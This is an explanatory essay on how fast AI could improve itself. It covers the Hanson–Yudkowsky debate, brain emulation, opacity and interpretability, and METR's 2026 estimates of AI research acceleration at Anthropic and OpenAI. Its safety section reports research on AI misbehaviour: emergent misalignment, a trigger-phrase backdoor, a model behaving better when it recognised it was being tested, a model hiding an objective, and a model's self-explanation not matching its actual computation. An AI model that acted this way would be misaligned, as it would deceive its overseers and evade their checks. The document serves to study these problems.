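If AI consists of many parts, a project that greatly improves one of them may still need the rest from its rivals. Hanson made a version of this argument in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He thought a mind's abilities depend mostly on its "content", the huge stock of facts, skills and tricks it has accumulated, and much less on its "architecture", the general design that uses them. A project that found a better architecture would still need the content, so no single insight would put it far ahead. Hanson admired Cyc, a project begun by Douglas Lenat in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

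In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a related picture that he called "comprehensive AI services". He envisioned a growing collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating documents or designing circuits, rather than the single general agent others imagined. One of these services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. AI would speed up AI research, but no single system would need to redesign itself. If someone built a powerful general agent, other people would already have services of similar ability and could use them to defend themselves.

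AI's record since 2008 counts against the idea that collections of specialised parts will stay ahead of more general systems. In 2016 Google began replacing its translation system, which was made of separately built components, with a single neural network that made far fewer errors. The following year, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, Go and shogi, and beat leading programs that specialists had refined for each game. In 2024 OpenAI entered the International Olympiad in Informatics with a model that used hand-designed strategies to generate and select programs, and it finished around the middle of the field. OpenAI later reported that o3, a more general model without those strategies, scored above the gold-medal threshold on the same problems.

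Yudkowsky had drawn this lesson from AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games or using content from other Go programs. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that useful products still needed a lot of detail specific to each job.

Language models partly support each of them. They depend on an enormous amount of content, as Hanson expected. But they learn it from text through one fairly simple method, so no one has to enter it by hand or buy it piece by piece from specialists. Most of that text is also available to every large AI company, so the need for content holds back a leader less than Hanson thought.

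The same network often does most of the reasoning in all of a company's AI services today, even though they still look modular from the outside. A company may sell dozens of these services, and a model may search the web, run programs and pass tasks to other agents. Improving the shared network can raise the quality of every service at once, which Drexler's picture was supposed to make unlikely. The better reason to doubt a runaway lead is that several companies sell general models of similar ability and copy one another's methods.

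### The dilemma about experiments

Some bottlenecks lie outside AI companies. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (November 2026), Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argued that slow physical experiments create a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast takeoff. He defines a fast takeoff as one lasting from minutes to a couple of weeks.

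In Luuk's model, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability b it recognises the best one. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share r of the available hypotheses are good. So:

chance of choosing a good hypothesis = b + (1 − b) × r

If half of all hypotheses are good, a superintelligent agent with b = 0.9 chooses a good one 95 per cent of the time, and an ordinary agent with b = 0.1 does so 55 per cent of the time, so the superintelligent agent progresses only 1.7 times as fast. If 1 per cent are good, the figures are about 90 and 11 per cent, and it progresses 8.3 times as fast. With these values of b, it can never progress more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

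Intelligence therefore helps most when there are many uncertain hypotheses and few good ones. Luuk argues that in physical science, these are the cases where researchers need experiments to decide between hypotheses, and experiments take time. When the remaining work is easy, progress can be quick, but superintelligence adds little.

Suppose that almost all hypotheses are wrong and each test takes six months. The ordinary agent needs about ten tests, or five years, for each discovery, and the superintelligent agent needs about seven months. If a new weapon required ten discoveries in sequence, the ordinary agent would take 50 years and the superintelligent one less than six. Six years is much too slow for Luuk's fast takeoff, but the superintelligent agent would still be more than eight times faster, and it could easily outpace the safeguards in the gradual argument.

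The ninefold limit depends on the values Luuk gave the agents. If ordinary researchers recognised the best hypothesis only one time in a thousand, the limit would be 900-fold. The model also fixes the time each test takes, but a more intelligent agent might design quicker tests, run many at once or learn more from each result. Luuk acknowledges that the simulations are not an empirical model of real AI systems and leave out knowledge gained by reasoning alone. To the last point, Luuk replies that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012.

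Luuk accepts that an AI system might also cause a catastrophe with knowledge that people already have. In that case, the delay would have to come from restrictions on what the system could do.

### Where experiments are quick

Software research is the obvious test of Luuk's dilemma because it can combine many uncertain hypotheses with very quick experiments. Luuk treats digital work as an exception. In the simulations, an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when each test took 100, but only 9.4 when each test took one.

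Anthropic's tests show how fast AI can improve under those conditions. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that these gains depend on how inefficient the original code was and don't represent gains in real training.

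Other software experiments are slower. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named computing power, real-world data collection and the time experiments take to run as possible bottlenecks. They also thought AI could save time by designing better experiments and removing subtle bugs.

An Anthropic project shows why small, quick experiments may not be enough. It tested how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one, using the result of training the stronger model on correct answers as the benchmark. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap to that benchmark in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

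Software research therefore resembles Simon's building, with many fast experiments inside a slower cycle of training large models. Suppose a company releases one generation of models a year, and each takes three months to train. If AI made all the other work instantaneous, the company could release four generations a year. It could go faster only by shortening the training or by improving models it had already trained. If each major advance needed a new training run, that limit would rule out a takeoff in days, but the company could still make four years' progress in one year.

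## Why brain-like systems may be hard to improve

AI companies mostly improve their models by training new ones. They seldom change parts of a finished model, because nobody understands the parts well enough to know what to change. Some people think this lack of understanding could limit AI progress. A system copied from a brain, or produced by training, can work without anyone understanding it, but engineers struggle to redesign what they don't understand. Progress could therefore stall near the level of the original system, which for a copied brain is roughly human level.

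A system is opaque if it works but nobody can explain how its parts produce its behaviour. Opacity could prevent people from redesigning the system's parts, making it more capable by any method, or verifying that it is safe. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because people can sometimes improve things they can't redesign. Farmers, for example, improved wheat for thousands of years without knowing that genes existed.

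### Copying a brain

The argument is clearest for whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain in software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a plan in which researchers would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, use the scans to work out its neurons and connections, and run the resulting model on a computer. They would need to know how each small part changes from moment to moment, but not how the parts together produce thought. Similarly, someone who knows no Hungarian can copy a Hungarian novel letter by letter, but would have to learn the language to write a better ending.

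In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson suggested that once such copies existed, companies might look for shortcuts that made an emulation cheaper to run, checking each time that it stayed sane. He expected them to cut the cost quickly by several factors of ten, after which further savings would be hard to find. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) assumes that people could copy emulations, or "ems", and run them at different speeds, but could not usefully reorganise them "beyond a limited set of tweaks".

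Even on that assumption, ems would change the world very quickly. An em running at a thousand times human speed would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produce other equipment. A society of ems could therefore do more and more even if there were a limit on how intelligent each em could become.

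In his essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson explains why brains should be hard to alter. Programmers have plenty of computer memory, so when they need something new they usually write a separate piece of code. Evolution could not add brain tissue as freely, because tissue takes up space and uses a lot of energy. To add an ability, evolution had to grow more tissue, remove something old or use existing tissue more efficiently. Over millions of years this produced a well-integrated, densely connected system with few separable parts. Hanson thinks this made brains powerful and general, but also hard to understand and modify.

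In a 2016 mailing-list exchange, *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as machine instructions, without the readable program they came from. Even with dozens of examples, he argued, it would be very hard to work out a general design. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles, which engineers could learn without tracing every connection. He also argued that the brain must have separable functions, because a few hundred electrodes and some software can bypass the spinal cord and several brain regions and still move a limb. Hanson answered that this one result doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, and that nobody knows how many principles are involved.

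Smigrodzki's example is better evidence about movement than about reasoning. The signals that move a limb must leave the brain along identifiable routes, but scientific judgement may depend on many regions at once.

Yudkowsky had raised a different objection in 2008, arguing that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would also know enough to upgrade it. *True Sources of Disagreement*, a post from the same debate, questions the assumption that nobody would open the black box to enlarge the brain or redesign its software. Carl Shulman added that millions of fast emulated copies of brilliant people could themselves study working emulations.

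Hanson has a partial reply. Engineers can shrink a music recording to a tenth of its size by removing detail that listeners don't notice, but this doesn't teach them to write a better song. Making an emulation cheaper to run might likewise require only finding out which details don't matter. However, the trial and error used to find those details could also be used to look for improvements. A company could make small changes to thousands of copies and keep the ones that reasoned better, without needing to know why the changes worked.

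Testing changes to brain-like systems would be ethically very different from testing ordinary software, because the failed versions might be people. Yudkowsky said that the search for shortcuts would involve torture and murder. Hanson didn't think it was obviously wrong to experiment on a willing volunteer or on oneself.

### How close emulation is

No one is close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which may produce the right outputs through a different internal process. Even a minimal emulation would have to include nearly all of a brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, represent different cell types and work at the timescale on which neurons fire.

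The main obstacle is a lack of data. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* found that nobody had recorded the activity of every neuron in an animal's brain. Faithful emulations of fruit flies and other animals with fewer than a million neurons might be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars or less. But a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a person about a million times as many.

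Maps of neural connections are getting much cheaper. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards a projected $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would still cost $86 billion. Current methods cost far more. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing, or between $100 and $300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons.

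A map of the brain would not explain how the brain works. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation, describes a campaign to award $100,000 for the first convincing demonstration of reading a non-trivial memory from a static brain map.

Hanson assumed in 2016 that when ems (brain emulations) arrived, other forms of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability. It now looks likely that other forms of AI will reach that level before ems arrive. If so, the argument's practical importance depends on whether it also applies to trained neural networks.

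### Chalmers's extendible method

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified extendibility as the property that decides whether a method of making AI can lead far beyond human intelligence. A method is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems.

Chalmers uses this idea to get from human-level AI to what he calls AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than any person. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, people will soon be able to extend the method, and doing so will produce AI+. The last two steps almost follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on whether the method is extendible.

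Biological reproduction produces human intelligence but isn't an extendible method, because, as Chalmers noted, better sex wouldn't produce genius babies. He thought brain emulation was probably not extendible either, since making an accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. But he expected machine learning to be extendible, because people could improve the learning algorithm and run the learning process for longer.

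Emulation could still lead to AI+ indirectly. Chalmers suggests that fast emulations might help find an extendible method, or that studying them might reveal how thinking works. Critics of the opacity argument can therefore accept that emulation isn't extendible and still expect an intelligence explosion to follow emulation.

Extendibility alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. Chalmers gives an example in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. No generation would ever be more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers doubts that returns would diminish like this, because fairly small differences in ability between people can lead to enormous differences in what they design.

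Chalmers also considers the possibility that human intelligence is a local maximum, meaning that any small change to the design would make it worse. Designers could escape by "hill-leaping", which means recognising a promising but quite different design and going straight to it. Opacity matters more here than his discussion suggests, because people can test small changes without understanding a system, but to make a good leap they need some idea of which different designs would work. An emulation that nobody understood could therefore remain at a local maximum for a long time.

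### Improving networks without understanding them

Modern neural networks have little in common with real brains. They descend from a simple mathematical model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the historian Matthew Cobb calls that model "complete rubbish" as an account of the brain. But the networks share with brains the feature that matters for this argument, which is that nobody designed their internal parts. A network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly changes them slightly in whatever direction reduces the network's errors, and no engineer decides what any particular weight is for.

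*Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* compares scanning a brain to knowing the weights of a neural network. AI companies know every weight in their models. They can copy a model exactly, record all its internal activity and run it again with one number changed, but they still can't explain most of what it does. This suggests that Chalmers and Shulman may have been too hopeful about how much people would learn from emulations.

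Yet networks have improved despite being opaque. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had nearly the same design as GPT-2 (2019), but more than a hundred times as many weights and far more training data. It could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples in its instructions, much better than GPT-2 could. Nobody had to find and redesign the parts of GPT-2 that handled those tasks. Adding weights and data reliably reduces a model's average error, as the scaling laws described earlier show.

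Even changes to a network's basic design often come from trial and error. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, then at Google, tested several versions of one component of the transformer and found that some worked better than the standard one. He offered no explanation in his paper, attributing their success to "divine benevolence". Many leading language models have since used one of these versions.

This is possible because developers understand the training process much better than they understand its product. The program that trains a model is fairly short and has parts that people can change and test separately. An emulation comes without a program like this, because the process that produced the original brain was evolution followed by years of childhood and education. The difference affects what developers can do with each:

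| Possible change | Emulated brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Make exact copies | Yes | Yes |
| Run it faster | Yes, with better hardware | Yes, with better hardware |
| Build a larger version and train it from the start | No known method | Yes |
| Improve the way it learns | Perhaps slightly, by trial and error | Yes |
| Edit one ability and leave the rest unchanged | Probably very difficult | Sometimes, for small edits |

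The strongest remaining argument for a stall near human level is that language models learn from human writing, so they might only ever imitate people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested a small version of this idea with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained networks to predict moves in games between players rated no higher than 1,000, a beginner's level. When made to choose its most probable moves, the network played at a rating of about 1,500. The players made different mistakes, so their errors partly cancelled out in the network's predictions. But a network trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them in the same way, perhaps because their play was less varied.

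A model that only imitates people may become only slightly more capable than they are. Developers can go further by letting a model practise on tasks where a computer can check the result, which is how AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player. Reasoning models also learn partly this way. Quick checks of this kind are less common outside mathematics and programming, so models could stay near the level of the people they imitate for longer in fields such as political judgement or long-term research planning.

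The record so far is strong evidence against the claim that opacity prevents improvement. Opacity could still become a much greater obstacle if the easy gains from scale and trial and error ran out, because further progress might then depend on understanding what goes on inside the network.

### Why deliberate edits spread

Opacity matters more when someone wants to change one thing in a finished network. Part of the difficulty resembles Hanson's account of the brain, in which evolution saves space by reusing tissue. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons, by storing each concept as a pattern across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Changing one neuron can therefore affect many unrelated concepts.

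Small edits can still succeed. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) located some of the weights that a language model used to recall facts and changed them so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then used the false fact in other contexts. But edits can do damage when they accumulate. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited the same models many times and found that the models gradually forgot earlier edits and other knowledge, until a further edit caused a sudden collapse.

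Retraining a model on a narrow task can have side effects elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

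The code alone was not enough to cause this. When the researchers changed the training examples so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misbehaviour did not appear. The network seems to have learned something more general from the original examples, such as how a malicious assistant would behave. Nobody had intended to teach it that, and someone who checked only its programming would not have noticed.

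A team at OpenAI led by Miles Wang later found part of the explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the team identified patterns of internal activity associated with different characters, including one it called a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples also largely reversed the misalignment.

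So people can sometimes understand and repair a side effect once they know about it, but they are much worse at predicting it. This supports a modest version of the claim that opacity blocks redesign. Developers can adjust a finished network, but they can't rebuild it part by part as they would a car engine, and they have to test widely for unintended changes.

The difficulty of improving brain-like systems also casts doubt on one kind of sudden takeoff, in which an AI reads and rewrites its own program within hours. A language model's abilities are mostly in its weights, and today's models understand their own weights no better than people do. They contribute to AI research by writing training code and running experiments, so their improvements still require training. A model that learned to interpret and edit its own weights could avoid much of the delay from training. Research into how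 networks work could therefore speed up AI progress while also making AI easier to check.

### How far people can see inside

Interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks from the inside. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates overlapping patterns in the network being studied into "features", many of which correspond to something a person can recognise. In 2024 Anthropic used this tool to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's responses constantly mentioned the bridge and even described the model as the bridge itself.

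By 2025 researchers could trace some of the steps a language model takes between a question and an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. They also found that the model's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match its internal computation, so asking a model to explain itself isn't a reliable substitute for examining that computation directly.

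These methods gave researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the methods captured only a fraction of the computation, and a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. In December the team announced that it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and towards narrower problems where partial understanding might help. At the start of 2026, researchers could explain some of a leading model's behaviour but could not give a complete account of any such model.

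### Opacity and safety

Partial understanding can be enough to improve a system, because developers need only find a change that raises its average score. It is a poor basis for showing that the system is safe, which requires ruling out rare and serious failures, including ones developers haven't thought of.

Mistakes can be easier to find in a system with readable rules than in a neural network. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to develop serious complications, so that the others could stay out of hospital. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate system that produced readable rules had concluded that patients with asthma were at low risk. Asthma patients in the hospital's records had done well because doctors had given them intensive care, so sending such patients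 home could have killed them. The researchers could see and remove the bad rule, but they had no similar way to find out what the networks had learned.

Developers who look only at an AI system's answers may also overestimate how safe it is if the system recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, it found internal patterns associated with the model treating a situation as artificial. Suppressing some of these patterns made the model misbehave more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

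In a more extreme case, Betley and colleagues trained a version of their model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, and seemed normal without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase could ask thousands of questions and find nothing wrong.

Interpretability can help here even when it is incomplete. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. But both the training data and the internal analysis helped, and the teams knew there was something to find.

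The claim that opacity prevents people from verifying safety therefore has the best support of the three claims about opacity, although better tools could weaken it. For the gradual argument, this means that opacity is unlikely to be a limiting factor, but is a reason to expect safeguards to fall behind as developers add computing power and training to networks they don't understand.

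## Whether AI progress is already accelerating

The main measures of AI capability are rising faster than they did three years ago, whereas progress should be slowing if coordination costs, bottlenecks or opacity were already holding AI back. People who study these measures disagree about whether the pace rose once, in about 2024, and has been steady since, or is rising again because AI systems now do part of the research. Extending the trend since 2024 should give good forecasts if the pace rose only once, but forecasts that are repeatedly too low if it is still rising.

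### One change of slope

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, roughly 90 per cent faster. That rate has changed little since. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch's figure as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These last two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods, so the gap between them is poor evidence of a further speed-up.

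Over the 2.4 years to September 2026, an extra seven points a year add up to about 17 points, or two years of progress at the old rate. But because the extra points came in fairly small steps, anyone who re-estimated the trend every few months would have been roughly right.

METR's time horizons probably reflect the same change. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. The horizon would then double every seven and a half months at 8 points a year and every four months at 15. METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four, so the two measures shouldn't count as separate signs of acceleration.

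The doubling time also depends on where the trend begins. In METR's January 2026 revision, it was 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about that revision, says the fastest pace will probably be temporary because much of it came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens the approaches that succeed.

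That source of growth should run out. Suppose, for example, that a company uses 99 units of computing power for ordinary training and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. A second tenfold increase raises it by 83 per cent, and a third makes it about five and a half times as large. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's whole supply of chips.

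### Why time horizons became less useful

By May 2026 METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. Measuring a horizon requires many tasks that are too long for the model, and METR had few. If a test has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, completing three instead of two raises a model's success rate on them from 40 to 60 per cent, and that one result determines whether its horizon appears to be shorter or longer than those tasks.

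Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

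Benchmark designers, like the developers who train models, prefer tasks with answers that a computer can check quickly. Scores can therefore improve faster than the judgement AI systems would need for recursive self-improvement, in which they would run research without people.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI speeds up research inside the company, which tests of released models can't show. They did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw unreleased models' scores and internal data on training, algorithms, staff numbers and AI use.

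METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

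METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls that figure very uncertain and thinks other causes were important in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. AI would then be speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, a large effect but less than a doubling.

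Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only one input. Anthropic could also have gained from more staff, better data or more experiments.

AI contributed mostly by helping researchers rather than replacing them. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that automated research posed very little risk, and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The size of the effect still surprised METR's team, which had expected diminishing returns and the need for computing power to prevent a large acceleration. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected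 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them. As a rough check, Redwood Research's method of converting staff productivity into AI progress, described in the section on bottlenecks, implies that staff would need to be about 3.7 times as productive for AI progress to be 1.7 times as fast.

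METR tentatively found that algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments would not be major bottlenecks in the next 12 months. It lacks confidence in this finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### How firm the doubling is

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies go faster. That reason is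 plausible, but the most important claims still lack independent confirmation.

METR has some independence because it takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and neither they nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how it all fitted together.

The evidence METR could publish depends heavily on how it analysed the scores. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. The baseline is one reason for the spread. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the typical rate for that period was 25 per cent higher, the estimate of 1.9 times would fall to about 1.5.

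When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says the gap may arise because the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up. Suppose the industry's best models gain 15 points a year, and a company that starts 8 points behind catches up in one year. That company gains 23 points, about one and a half times as many, even though the industry as a whole hasn't sped up. This extra growth ends once the company has caught up.

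The index could also overstate or understate progress outside benchmarks. It concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other tasks. But METR saw signs that growth in the index sometimes understated growth in models' real-world effects.

### Public and internal models

thezvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see one jump in scores, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace. He thinks this interpretation no longer works once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

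Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models, as Infobae explains. Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, according to The Indian Express. They are the most relevant models for judging the current pace, but a trend based on a few recent data points can change quickly when another is added.

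Delays before release can also hide an acceleration. Suppose a company's best internal model gains 2 points a month, and the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows from two months to five over a year. The released models then show only nine months of progress that year, gaining 18 points while the internal ones gain 24. A company that postponed releases for safety reasons would seem to be slowing down even if its research were not.

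Total revenue across companies can accelerate even when each company's growth rate is fairly steady. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at about tenfold. The total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it.

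Some of the disagreement is about wording. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. That figure can be described as "less than two" or "about two", but the two phrases give readers different impressions. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

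### What agents can finish on their own

OpenAI has published more detail about how its AI agents perform on real research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimates how often they complete a task without help. The first two rows of the table give its results. The last two rows are rough estimates, made by drawing a METR-style curve through those results and treating the tasks as typically three and six hours long:

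| Measure | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50 per cent horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Estimated 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon more than doubled in seven months, but the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. The 80 per cent estimates are extrapolated a long way from tasks of several hours, but Naam gets a similar figure, about 16 minutes, from OpenAI's data after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He estimates about nine minutes from similar data at Google.

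As with Claude Opus 4.5, the gap between the two horizons could come from differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of tasks that involved launching them and 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam argues that these results discredit forecasts based on benchmarks. Extrapolating from capability scores gives an 80 per cent horizon 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that predicted very rapid automation of AI research, overestimated the OpenAI horizon more than a hundredfold. Part of the gap was predictable, because METR times generally skilled people, and an expert who already knows a project may finish the same task up to ten times as fast.

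A 33-fold gap amounts to only about five doublings. If real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would reach the benchmark's present level in 20 months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, which would mean that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of progress as well as the current level. OpenAI's data support him at 80 per cent reliability, but at 50 per cent the horizon doubled about every five months, only slightly slower than on METR's benchmark.

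OpenAI warns that part of the improvement could also come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate to agents. The figures overstate the agents' progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, and understate it if they trusted better agents with harder work.

Counting only unaided successes can also understate how useful an agent is, because one that does most of a task and leaves a researcher to finish it may save hours but still counts as a failure. In one OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Low reliability at OpenAI is therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people.

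TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that heavy use of agents doesn't prove that research is faster either. OpenAI's researchers ran their agents for 11 times as long in October as in May. But OpenAI said in a September report that the overall pace of progress would probably lag behind such measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. The average gain of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's internal index since August 2025 shows no dramatic acceleration, though it could hide a recent change.

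Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may be close to automating it by the end of that year. OpenAI's uneven results suggest the share may not keep rising so smoothly, since companies will probably automate the easiest work first.

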